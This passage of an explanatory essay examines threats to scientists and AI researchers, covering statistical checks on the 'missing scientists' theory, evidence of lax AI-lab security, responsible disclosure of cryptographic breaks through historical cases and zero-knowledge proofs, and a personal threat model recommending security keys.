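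Officials gradually lost interest in the theory. IBTimes UK's *Missing Scientists Mystery Hits Deadline Day* (2026) reports that the Pentagon told the committee it had no active national security investigation of any missing person who had worked on its most restricted programmes. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Fox News in late April that some of the people were not scientists, and promised a final report "in short order". Two days later President Trump said there was "not much of a connection", as LatestLY's *‘Not Much of a Connection’* reports. The FBI does not seem to have published its report.

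### How many cases to expect

The statistician David Hand offers a simple calculation in Scientific American's *Math and statistics help explain the FBI's “missing scientists” cases*. About 200,000 adults go missing in the United States each year, and about 70,000 people work in areas connected with nuclear energy. The country has roughly 267 million adults, so if nuclear workers go missing as often as anyone else, the expected number each year is

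200,000 ÷ 267,000,000 × 70,000 ≈ 52

or roughly 50. Someone who thinks it sinister that a few nuclear workers have vanished should therefore ask what happened to the other 45 or so.

Most people who go missing turn up within days or weeks, while the people on the list stayed missing for months. If 2 per cent of disappearances last that long, which is only a guess, the expected number among 70,000 workers is about one a year. Compared with that rate, the four lasting disappearances in New Mexico between May 2025 and February 2026 look less ordinary. The comparison is rough, because two of the four had retired and one was an Air Force officer, so they came from a larger population than current nuclear workers. Still, Hand's figure of 50 can't explain the New Mexico cases by itself.

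West's calculation uses deaths, which are easier to compare. He estimates that about 700,000 Americans in aerospace and nuclear work have top secret clearance. At ordinary death rates, about 4,000 of them would die over the 22 months that the original list of ten was supposed to cover, including 70 by murder and 180 by suicide. These figures are probably too high, since people with steady jobs who have passed a background check are less likely than average to die violently. But even a quarter of those figures would mean about 18 murders and 45 suicides. The list contained two murders, and one of the victims studied planets around other stars.

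In the New Mexico cases, police reported no evidence of foul play involving the general, the foreman or the assistant. The general and the custodian each left home with a gun, and a handgun lay near the assistant's body. The general and the assistant had left their phones behind. These details are hard to reconcile with abduction, although nobody knows for certain what happened to any of these people.

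### Why the average misleads

In CBS News' *FBI investigating deaths and disappearances of staff at secretive government laboratories*, Scott Roecker, a former government specialist in nuclear security, says a foreign state would gain little from killing American nuclear scientists. The United States has thousands of them, he says, so Iran could achieve nothing strategic by killing 10 or 20.

Iran's own scientists faced a very different risk. Israel killed eleven of them in the war of June 2025, after cutting a list of 100 names to about a dozen. If all eleven were on both lists, the death rate was 11% for the original list and about 90% for the shorter one.

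| Group | Approximate size | Known killings by a foreign state | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear workers in 2025 | 70,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Iranian nuclear experts during the 12-day war | 3,000 (a guess) | 11 | 0.4% |
| Scientists on Israel's longer list | 100 | 11 | 11% |
| Scientists on Israel's shortlist | 12 | 11 | 92% |

The last row is partly circular, because Israel chose these men in order to kill them. But the table shows that a national average would have been little help to a man on the shortlist in judging his own risk. He could have correctly calculated that an Iranian nuclear expert had less than a 1 per cent chance of dying in an Israeli attack when his own chance was above 90 per cent. He could have made a better estimate by asking whether he belonged to the secret weapons programme, how many people could do his job, and whether an enemy of his country had killed colleagues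 like him before.

His own past would also have misled him. For years attackers had mostly struck scientists on the road, but the danger at home then rose within months.

There is no record of such killings among AI researchers, so their rate can't be calculated directly. But statisticians have a rule of thumb that if an event has not happened in n person-years (one person-year is one person observed for one year), the true rate is probably below 3/n. Scher puts the number of people able to advance the most capable AI systems in the tens of thousands. If there were 30,000 of them and no state killed any over five years, that makes 150,000 person-years, so the rate was probably below 1 in 50,000 a year. West's figures put the ordinary risk of murder higher, at about 1 in 18,000 a year. However, the rule assumes that everyone faces the same risk and that the risk stays constant, and neither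 was true in Tehran.

Less extreme harms also vary with a person's role. Someone will probably try to get Ana, the mathematician with a secret way to break encryption, to reveal it or try to steal it, since strangers approach thousands of people who know less valuable things. Her television appearances will probably bring her some abuse. Whether officials stop her at the airport depends mainly on her passport and where she travels. Averaging these risks into a single estimate would make theft seem less likely than it is and assassination more likely.

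### How good is the evidence that researchers underestimate the risk?

The best-known evidence about AI companies comes from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies. For a project coordinated with the State Department, it spoke to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies. Its founders told The Washington Times (2024) that some of the companies' views of their own security were "totally untethered to reality". They said that researchers took their laptops to Starbucks to work, and that some used laptops to run experiments on AI models without proper supervision.

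In one of the firm's stories, an AI worker asked a security official about Chinese theft. The official was not worried, because no model resembling the company's had appeared in China. That reasoning holds only if a spy agency would reveal what it had stolen, or at least if a Chinese company would enter the stolen model in public rankings.

The story reached the newspaper third-hand, and Gladstone AI would not say which companies had which problems, to protect its sources. The firm also works on AI security for the government, so it benefits when officials are worried. One of its founders said that American AI work was "just being stolen on a routine basis", but the examples in the article do not establish this. The State Department said the assessment did not necessarily represent its views, and Google DeepMind said it took security seriously. At least one company was aware of the risk,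 since Google DeepMind had told members of Congress in 2023 that it was rethinking what it published because of concerns about China.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a similar account in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the leading AI companies' most important secrets, with almost no background checks or compartmentation, and that a spy could learn a lot by going to parties in San Francisco or looking through office windows. The companies compared their security with that of other startups, but he thought they should compare it with that of defence projects. By his account, Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security, admitted to being at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4.

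Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and could describe its habits first-hand, but he also had a grievance. The company had dismissed him that spring, and he says this was partly because he had complained to its board about security. OpenAI denies that this was a reason. He predicted that American companies would leak crucial breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period is over, but his prediction is hard to check because the strong models China has produced since then could be due to theft, published American research or its own researchers' skill.

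The Alan Turing Institute, the main source on British universities, found that awareness of the risk is patchy. According to ITPro, it also found that academics have little incentive to follow the government's security guidance, especially when under pressure to publish. Neither finding measures how accurately researchers estimate the risk.

All of this is better evidence of careless habits than of mistaken beliefs. A researcher who opens her laptop in a café may think that spies are common and not care, or may care but want to finish her work. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of researchers how likely they think an approach, a theft or an attack is, and compared their answers with what happens. The closest is the 2023 survey of researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, most of whom did not feel safe, though they mainly feared the American government.

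The situation in 2024 is also a poor guide to the present, because AI companies have since tightened their security and their staff have heard about Linwei Ding's conviction, the recorder at OpenAI and the attack on Sam Altman's home. Employees of the largest companies may now overestimate the risk of violence because it is on the news, while people at small companies and universities may still underestimate the risk of theft. This is a guess, but it fits Gladstone AI's finding that security was far worse at smaller AI companies.

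### Why researchers might underestimate it

The best-measured explanation is *optimism bias*, the tendency to think that bad things are more likely to happen to other people. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events*, Neil Weinstein (1980) asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. They can't all have been right, because the members of a group can't, on average, have a below-average risk.

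Weinstein also found that the bias depended on how much control people thought they had over an event. A researcher who believes that spies fool only careless people, and that she is careful, may therefore be especially optimistic. In a second study, students became less optimistic, though still somewhat unrealistic, after reading other students' lists of what affected their own chances. They had apparently overlooked other people's advantages.

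The psychologists Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn (2011) objected that some of this apparent optimism may be a statistical artefact. When an event is rare, most people have a below-average risk. If one engineer in a group of 100 is a target, the other 99 can correctly say that they are safer than average. Weinstein's method can't distinguish them from the target who wrongly believes the same. Nobody has tested whether the bias affects scientists' views of espionage, so applying it to them is a reasonable extrapolation from studies of students thinking about illness and divorce.

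Another explanation is that researchers get little feedback. A driver who takes corners too fast has near misses, but an engineer whose files have been copied may notice nothing. Suppose a security team thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that someone stole its company's model weights last year. If it would have noticed 90 per cent of thefts, then finding nothing should reduce its estimate to about 9 per cent. If it would have noticed only 20 per cent, the estimate should fall only to about 44 per cent. The official in Gladstone AI's story acted as if his company would have noticed most thefts, but he had no evidence that it would.

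Google took 19 months to discover Ding's first upload, which is good evidence that companies can miss thefts for a long time. Such delays probably make their staff somewhat too confident, though this is conjecture.

Science also has strong norms of openness. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep work on fission secret from the Nazis. *Situational Awareness*, drawing on a history of the bomb, recounts that Niels Bohr, the most respected physicist at one discussion, insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. The norm is well documented and explains why researchers share ideas with strangers, but it doesn't necessarily make them think sharing is safe. Bohr objected partly on principle and partly because he believed nobody could build the bomb anyway.

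Rewards for publishing and for speed can make people careless even when they estimate the risk correctly. A doctoral student who delays a paper for a security review may lose the credit to a rival, while a leak would mostly harm her university or country. Aschenbrenner describes the same problem among companies. A precaution that slows one company by 10 per cent could make it lose the race to its competitors, although he thinks the country would benefit if every company adopted it. The institute's finding on incentives supports this explanation, but nobody has measured how much of the carelessness these rewards cause.

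Researchers may also keep talking openly after their field becomes strategically valuable. AI researchers published nearly everything until a few years ago. Those who learned to work in those years now hold valuable secrets, and may still talk as they did before. Nuclear physicists went through a similar change in about two years. Aschenbrenner writes that employees of quantitative trading firms could destroy a firm's advantage in an hour of conversation, yet the firms mostly keep their secrets. This suggests that researchers can learn to keep secrets too, but trading firms have always depended on secrecy, so their staff never had to unlearn openness.

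Finally, junior staff may believe they are too unimportant for anyone to target. There is little direct evidence on how common this belief is among researchers. The closest evidence comes from the cryptocurrency owners who thought they had too little money to be targets. There is stronger evidence that this belief is wrong. John Vassall was targeted although he was a clerk, and in the model of target selection, the little-known engineer was a better target than the famous executive.

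### Seeing plots that are not there

Researchers and the public can also overestimate the danger. The medical sociologist Robert Bartholomew, quoted in IBTimes UK, described the missing-scientists theory as *apophenia*, the tendency to see meaningful links between unrelated events.

Hand describes two errors that make such links easy to find. One is the *near-enough effect*, in which people loosen the definition of a match until more cases fit. The theory drew early support from the murder of the MIT physicist, who worked on nuclear fusion. The next murder victim was an astronomer, so a writer described both men as experts in "planetary catastrophes". Later lists included a pharmaceutical researcher and a property custodian, and by then a match required only some connection with science or government.

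The other is the *look-elsewhere effect*, a term from physics. Someone who finds no pattern in one place searches others until one turns up. Suppose that people connected with New Mexico's laboratories and bases average one lasting disappearance a year. By chance alone, four or more will happen in about 2 per cent of years, so such a year looks suspicious. But someone who checks 50 groups of similar size, such as those in California, Texas, the space industry and vaccine research, has about a 60 per cent chance of finding such a cluster in at least one.

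The locations of the cases made the pattern look stronger. West points out that the ten original cases all came from Los Angeles, New Mexico and the Boston area, where about 150,000 aerospace and nuclear workers have clearances. A list of such workers would tend to include people from those places whatever had happened to them. He also notes that none of the ten came from Huntsville, Alabama, another centre of rocket research. The list later grew to 14 and came to include three people with ties to the Huntsville area, because people kept adding names, some from years before the supposed campaign began.

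Scientific training does not prevent this mistake. The physicist Michio Kaku told Fox News that nothing like it had ever happened before, but something very similar had happened in Britain. A journalist there listed 25 scientists and engineers in the defence industry who died between 1982 and 1990, several of whom had worked for the electronics company Marconi. Some of the deaths were bizarre, and people blamed the KGB, the Americans or the British government. Coroners attributed most of them to suicide or accident, and investigators found no link. Most of the dead had worked on separate projects, many of them unclassified.

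A real campaign is usually easier to recognise. Joseph Rodgers, who studies nuclear issues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told CBS News that he would have been more suspicious if all the Americans had worked on one project or weapon. The killings in Iran stood out by that test because all eleven men on Israel's list had worked for one organisation. A security officer who hears of a worrying cluster can ask whether the people had the same knowledge, whether a single attacker could have reached them, and who decided which cases to include.

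False alarms do harm. Relatives of several people on the American list said the theory had made their grief worse, and FBI agents spent time on cases that state police were already investigating. Researchers who believed the theory might also have taken the wrong precautions, such as buying a gun instead of checking who was offering to pay them for advice.

Suspecting people because of their nationality is a more damaging error. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 2,000 researchers from a rival country steals secrets, compared with one in 20,000 of everyone else. A company that employs 500 people from that country and 9,500 others should expect 0.25 thieves in the first group and 0.475 in the second. About two thirds of the expected theft therefore comes from people the company does not suspect, even though people from the rival country are ten times as likely to steal. A manager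 who distrusts everyone in the first group is also wrong about 1,999 of every 2,000 of them.

Such suspicion can also make theft harder to detect. Officials from a researcher's home country may contact her, sometimes through her parents. The China Initiative gave many researchers of Chinese descent reason to think that reporting such contact would make them suspects. If she keeps quiet for that reason, her employer loses its best chance of an early warning.

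Claims about intelligence agencies often go further than the evidence. Some forum posters argue that outsiders mostly meet an agency's least competent staff, because capable people in sensitive jobs rarely leave or talk. This is a sensible warning against assuming that an agency is harmless. But some of them also suggest that agencies might target people who campaign against dangerous virus research, without naming a case in which one did. One poster called it an unambiguous mistake to dismiss modern lie detection as inaccurate, but cited a paper that advised courts to keep excluding brain-scan evidence until the method had proved reliable.

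Their argument has the same flaw as that of the security official who saw no stolen models and concluded that nobody had stolen any. They see no secret operations against campaigners and take this as a sign of how well the agency hides them. An agency that hides its operations and one that has none would look the same from outside, so the lack of visible operations is not evidence for either view. A campaigner in California who fears the fate of Iran's scientists would need some reason to think that an agency wants her dead and that killing her would achieve something it could not achieve more easily by ignoring her.

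## What a discoverer can do with a dangerous result

Marta, another hypothetical mathematician, works alone at a university. She has found a way to factor large numbers fast enough for an ordinary computer cluster to break an RSA-2048 key in a day. These keys protect much of online banking and the web, and they are safe only because nobody can find the two prime factors of a particular 617-digit number in any reasonable time. Unlike Ana, Marta has no colleagues who can follow her argument and no company security team to call.

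Marta could keep the method secret, publish it, tell an authority, coordinate with the people who can fix the problem, or prove that she has the method without revealing it. People usually debate which option is best for the public, but each one also changes who has a reason to pressure her.

### Keeping silent

No one has a reason to threaten Marta if she tells nobody about her result. The danger starts when someone suspects she has found something, perhaps because she asked a friend an oddly specific question. From then on, she is the only person who could supply the result.

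The motive for coercion is strongest when one person holds a secret and means to keep it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an intelligence service would gain $10 million a day from reading messages its rivals can't read, and that it needs 30 days to force the method out of its discoverer. If she would otherwise keep the secret for three years, the service gets 1,065 days of exclusive use, worth about $10.7 billion. If she is due to publish in 90 days, it gets 60 days, worth $600 million. After she publishes, it can read the paper instead of coercing her.

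Some people would also want to suppress the method. A government that already uses it could protect its advantage by imprisoning or killing Marta. Giving copies to friends would make that pointless, but would not protect the method from theft.

A discoverer's silence gains the public time only if nobody else is close to the same discovery. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented the encryption method now called RSA. The agency kept it secret until 1997, but three researchers at MIT had found the same method by 1977.

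AI may shorten such intervals. On 3 September 2026 an engineer at the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number from a public list of challenges, and broke a record that had stood since 2020. He used a known algorithm and adapted the software to graphics chips with help from AI agents, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). The main computation took about two weeks and would have cost roughly $414,000. The new record fell 16 days later, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). An Anthropic engineer factored the larger number with help from Claude and up to 2,048 high-end chips, as Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) reports.

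Neither engineer found a new way to factor, and neither result threatens RSA-2048. The results show how fast two teams with similar tools can improve a published method. They are weaker evidence of how fast others would find an unpublished idea. But if an AI model helped Marta find her method, other people can ask the same model the same question.

### Publishing

If Marta posts the full proof online, spies and criminals no longer need her to explain it. Banks and browser makers can start replacing RSA, but criminals can use the method the same day, and anyone who has stored old encrypted messages can read them.

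Publishing the result does not remove the motive to punish the discoverer. Her government might prosecute her for exporting controlled technology or revealing a state secret, especially if its own agencies were already using the method. Someone who lost his savings to a thief who used the method might blame her too. She could publish anonymously, but she would give up the credit, and someone might still recognise her style.

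By 2011, virologists in Rotterdam and Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu, which rarely spreads between people, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in flu research. That December, the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Leading flu researchers then began a planned 60-day pause in such work, which eventually lasted about a year.

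The plan to publish censored versions of the papers failed, partly because nobody had a workable way to give the full details to the health officials and scientists who needed them. The Rotterdam team had also described its results at a conference before then. In March 2012, after the teams revised their papers, the advisers changed their minds and backed the Wisconsin paper unanimously and the Rotterdam paper by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full that year.

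The Dutch government treated sending the Rotterdam manuscript to an American journal as an export of dual-use technology. The lead researcher could have faced up to six years in prison for sending it without a licence. He applied for one under protest and received it in April.

Nobody is known to have misused the papers, though this doesn't show how large the risk was. Repeating the experiments takes a secure laboratory and much tacit knowledge, whereas any competent programmer could run Marta's algorithm. When a paper conveys a discovery more completely, people have less need of its author, but anyone can misuse the discovery more easily.

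### Telling an authority

Leo Szilard tried to keep a dangerous idea secret before anyone had discovered fission. In 1933 he thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one reaction set off the next, and in 1934 he applied for a British patent, although he did not yet know which element would work. Because an ordinary patent is public, he offered his to the government on condition that it stayed secret. The War Office saw no reason for secrecy, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936, and it remained secret until 1949.

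Officials may dismiss a discovery they don't understand, or understand it and start to worry about the discoverer. In 1939 Szilard helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Three years later the general in charge of the American bomb project drafted an order to intern Szilard as an enemy alien for the rest of the war. The secretary of war refused to sign it, but army agents followed Szilard.

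Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated in 1940 that a bomb might need only a small amount of a rare form of uranium. They described the result in a memorandum to British officials instead of publishing it. The government set up a committee to pursue the idea but at first excluded both men from it because of their Austrian and German origins.

AI companies have also taken discoveries to the government. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that such companies had disclosed findings that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. The agencies warned the public without revealing how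 to exploit the findings. However, their joint statement also didn't name the affected systems, so ordinary companies had only hints about what to replace first (IBTimes UK, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption*, 2026).

If Marta told her government, silencing her would no longer suppress the method. Foreign intelligence services would still want it, and they could also seek it from officials. But her own government would have a new reason to control her, because its codebreaking agencies would want to use the method and stop her from telling anyone else. It could impose a secrecy order if she had applied for a patent, or stop her at the border. Whistleblower laws would not help her much, since a theorem is not evidence of wrongdoing. Her disclosure would benefit the public if officials used it to repair the country's systems, but harm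 the public if they left those systems vulnerable in order to spy.

### Coordinating with the people who can fix it

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use to find one another. A server attached one of 65,536 identifying numbers to each translation request and accepted the first reply with the same number. Kaminsky worked out how to make a server send repeated requests, so an attacker who kept guessing would soon hit the right number and could then send a bank's customers to a fake site.

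Kaminsky told a few experts, and on 31 March sixteen people met at Microsoft to plan a repair. On 8 July the main software makers released patches together. A patched server also varied the port, or numbered channel, it used to send each question. An attacker had to guess that number too, which raised the possible combinations from thousands to as many as billions. Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw at a conference on 6 August and asked others not to speculate publicly about it before then.

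The secret lasted 13 days after the patches came out. On 21 July another researcher posted a good guess at the details, and a security company that already knew them accidentally published them. Attack code appeared within days. Many servers were still unpatched, but because of the months of secret work, their owners had a patch available to install.

Before July, a criminal could have gained a great deal by pressuring Kaminsky or anyone else at the meeting for details of the flaw. Those details became less valuable as operators patched their servers, and after the leak nobody needed Kaminsky to explain the flaw.

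Such a plan works only if the repair is ready before the secret gets out. Best practice is to wait 30 days after releasing a patch before publishing the technical details, according to Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). Marta would have to wait years for the whole internet to replace RSA, and hundreds of people would need to know why they were hurrying.

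Waiting can also do harm when nothing needs urgent repair. In November 2026 Anthropic's unreleased models found a quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind the main replacements for RSA. The company shared the findings privately with cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat, CIRG Says*. Researchers who reviewed the attack said it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains (NPR, *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

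By then rumours had spread that an AI company had cracked RSA-2048, and Germany's cybersecurity agency was looking into them. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had obtained a copy of the research, asked why it was up to "random folks like me" to reassure people. Anthropic could have said much earlier that the result did not concern RSA.

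Some of the public's anger fell on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had not made the discovery but had told readers of his blog that he was almost certain a major result existed. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson says that hundreds of people then attacked him online. One demanded that his university fire him, and another, whose account was full of antisemitism, asked a chatbot whether he was Jewish. Aaronson had also repeated a rumour he could not confirm, that one or more companies could factor large numbers quickly (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*, 2026). Repeating it probably helped spread the fear, but he would have attracted some abuse even if he had been more careful.

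### Proving the result without revealing it

Marta could factor the 2048-bit number on the public list of challenges and post the two primes. Anyone could multiply them and see that she had a method, without learning what it was. The Cognition engineer did something similar for a few days in September, when he offered very few details beyond a remark about paper and pencil that Scientific American thought might be a joke.

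If a claim is harder to check, the discoverer may need a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces others that the discoverer knows something without revealing it. Trail of Bits, a security company, gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. The proof shows that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Google published such a proof in March 2026. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, could break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin. After some preparation, it could find a key in about nine minutes. That is nearly 20 times fewer qubits than an earlier estimate, though nobody has yet built a machine that large.

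Google's researchers withheld the circuits, the lists of operations that a quantum computer would run. They gave each secret circuit to a public program, which tested the main step of the attack on about 9,000 random inputs and counted the operations. The program generated these inputs from the circuit itself, which made it very hard for Google to choose easy ones. A zero-knowledge proof showed that the circuits had passed without revealing them. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) say that Google spoke to the US government about how to share the work, and they urge other teams to do the same.

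Trusting a proof of this kind requires trusting the software that checks it. In April, Trail of Bits used bugs in Google's program to forge a proof of an even better circuit that supposedly used none of the most resource-intensive operations. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims stood.

Google's circuits stayed secret for 63 days, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026). André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, then published circuits that needed almost the same number of qubits and slightly fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. Gidney, a Google researcher, had expected this. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he explains that an earlier Google paper had already described the key technique. He adds that announcing a hidden solution draws rivals to the problem, and that knowing a solution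 exists can make it easier to find.

Gidney's other objection concerns the discoverer's safety. Cryptographers joke grimly about "rubber-hose cryptanalysis", which means beating someone until they give up a secret. Gidney writes that a zero-knowledge proof hides the solution but "does reveal who to apply the hose to". He thinks it would be idiotic for the only person who knew such a shortcut to announce it this way if machines that could run it already existed. He now wants researchers to publish openly.

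Gidney's warning fits Marta better than it fits Google. Google's researchers worked as a team, and no existing computer could run their circuits, whereas Marta is alone and her method runs on ordinary machines. Posting the primes gives the public a convincing reason to abandon RSA, but Marta bears most of the risk. Perhaps nobody suspects her before she posts them, but afterwards every intelligence service knows that the method works and that she has it.

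Even a small proof that someone knows about a result can reveal too much. In November, someone who had been briefed on Anthropic's attack posted a hash of the paper's title, a digital fingerprint meant to prove later that he had known it. A hash can't be reversed, but an outsider used AI models to guess likely titles until one matched. Adding a long random string to the title before hashing it would have prevented this.

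### When one optimist decides for everyone

Marta's restraint achieves little if someone else has the same result and publishes it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When each member of a group can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits is likely to act, even if everyone means well.

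Suppose publishing a result would do more harm than good, and each researcher with the result has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If n researchers judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Researchers with the result | Chance that at least one publishes | Chance that a majority votes to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
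| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 69% | 0.03% |

Bostrom and his co-authors propose that each member should give weight to what the group would decide, for example by discussing the question or accepting a vote. The table somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because researchers in one field often share the same blind spots. Giving every member a veto would instead block too many beneficial results. If publication would do good and each of five researchers independently had a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it, at least one would block it 41 per cent of the time.

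In February 1939, Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to withhold any finding that fission releases the neutrons needed for a chain reaction. Joliot-Curie's team published that finding in March, and in April it estimated how many neutrons each fission released. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, in New York, then published their own results, because withholding them no longer achieved much. Two days after the April paper, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about a possible nuclear explosive. They might have written anyway, since fission itself was public knowledge.

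The push for silence succeeded in 1940. The war had changed many minds, and an American committee led by the physicist Gregory Breit gave journal editors somewhere to send sensitive papers. Authors could submit their work, have the date recorded and wait until after the war to publish, without giving up credit for being first. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that foreign journals no longer carried papers on fission. He inferred that other countries were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

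Silence can also leave defenders unprepared. Babbush and colleagues warn that people who overestimate the resources an attack requires may put off replacing their systems until it is too late for an orderly change. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson recalls that Google's decision reminded him of Frisch and Peierls's unpublished calculation. The cryptographers and security experts he most respected rejected the comparison. They told him that decades of experience favoured publishing, and that frightening people who still used vulnerable systems might be just what was needed.

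Their argument is strongest in fields where defenders can act on a warning. Replacements for RSA already exist, and companies have started to build them into Chrome, iMessage and Signal. Health officials who read the H5N1 papers could watch for dangerous mutations, but they had no comparable fix.

Marta would probably do best to combine several options. She could take legal advice, since sharing the proof with foreigners might break export rules, and then give the proof to a few trusted cryptographers. They could check her judgement as well as her mathematics, and silencing her would no longer keep the method secret. Twenty-one cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group in November 2026 to advise "on how to disclose a break", according to Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation*. A group like this could warn the public to stop using RSA without naming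 Marta, and set an early date for publishing the proof. Some organisations would still be using RSA on that date, and she might still face prosecution once her name came out.

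## What an individual researcher can do

Although few researchers will ever have to decide what to do with a result like Marta's, many have an unpublished method, a work login and a name that strangers can look up. They can protect themselves fairly well in a weekend if they first work out what they are protecting and from whom.

### A threat model for one researcher

Lena, another hypothetical researcher, has spent four years at a large AI company. She works on making training cheaper, and she is one of twelve people who know a technique the company has not published. She can read the training code but cannot copy the model weights. Her parents and brother live in the country where she grew up. She still holds its passport and visits every summer. She appears on podcasts, and about 15,000 people follow her posts about AI.

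Lena can write a *threat model* in an evening. This is a statement of who might act against her, what they want, how they would try to get it, and what would stop them.

Lena starts by listing what she needs to protect. The *Checklist for high-profile individuals* from NCSC New Zealand, the country's cyber security agency, begins with a list of all one's accounts and devices. Lena finds that her most important account is an old personal email address, because anyone who gets into it can reset most of her other passwords. She adds the technique, her access to the code, and her family to the list. The technique will probably lose most of its value within a year or so.

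Next Lena asks who would want any of this. *Personal Safety and Security for High-Risk Individuals*, from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), lists six signs that someone is at high risk. At least three apply to Lena. Her work on a contentious subject is public, she has information that would attract a hostile state, and people have threatened others in similar jobs.

| Who might act | What they want | Likeliest route | Cheapest defence |
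|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence service or front company | The technique | A friendly offer of paid advice or a joint project | Check the offer through a second channel |
| Criminals | Money, or a login they can sell | A fake login page sent to her personal email | Two security keys |
| Officials in her home country | Her skills, or information about her employer | Questions during her summer visit, or a call to her parents | Travel with little data and a check-in plan |
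| A stranger who is angry about AI | To frighten or hurt someone in the industry | Her home address, from a people-search website | Have the address removed |

Rough guesses are enough to decide what to do first. Suppose Lena thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will send her a well-made phishing message this year, and a 20 per cent chance that she would fall for it. Her risk of losing the account is then 10 per cent. If security keys prevent 90 per cent of such losses, they lower the risk by 9 percentage points for about three hours' work.

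By comparison, the record so far suggests that the chance of a foreign state killing any given AI researcher is below 1 in 50,000 (0.002 per cent) a year. Even if Lena considers her death a thousand times worse than a stolen account, a perfect defence against assassins would be worth less than a quarter as much to her as the keys.

She can therefore ignore assassination, abduction from her own street and online theories about dead scientists. She can also ignore most rude replies to her posts, but not one that mentions where she lives. She should reassess her risk if she joins a military project, if her two countries come close to war, or if most of the twelve people who know the technique leave. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, suggests that researchers review their exposure every few months.

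### Security keys and hardened phones

A hardware security key is a small device that its owner plugs into a computer or taps on a phone to log in. It works only with the web address where the owner registered it, so a fake login page gets nothing useful. A code sent by text message is weaker, because a victim can type it into the fake page and the attacker can enter it on the real one seconds later.

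The best-known evidence on protecting accounts is Google's *New research* (2019), which reports a year-long study with two universities. Codes sent by text message stopped 76 per cent of targeted attacks, and prompts on the user's phone stopped 90 per cent. None of the users who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing. Some of the attackers were criminals who charged about $750 to break into a chosen account and kept trying for a month or more.

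Google did not say how many people relied only on security keys, and those who choose them may be unusually careful. That kind of self-selection can't explain the results among Google's own staff, who all had to use keys from early 2017. Thubron's *Google says none of its employees have been phished* reports that the company knew of no successful phishing of a work account among its more than 85,000 employees. Keys do not protect against insiders, such as Linwei Ding, who was a Google employee.

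Passkeys use the same method but usually store the secret on a phone or computer. In April 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began recommending them wherever a website supports them, according to Biometric Update's *UK NCSC formally recommends switch to passkeys, reversing decades of guidance*. NCSC's *Passkeys not perfect getting better* explains that many passkeys synchronise across a person's devices, but a passkey stored on a physical key never leaves that key. Lena could use physical keys for her email and for the account that synchronises her passkeys, and ordinary passkeys for everything else.

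Lena could lose her security key, so she should register two and keep the second somewhere else. If she leaves account recovery by text message switched on, an attacker can use that instead of the key. Malware on her computer can take over a session after she has logged in. In messaging apps, attackers try to add their own device to a victim's account, often by persuading the victim to scan a QR code or share a verification code. The NCSC (2026) attributed a growing number of these attacks to Russia-based groups and advised people to check their list of linked devices regularly.

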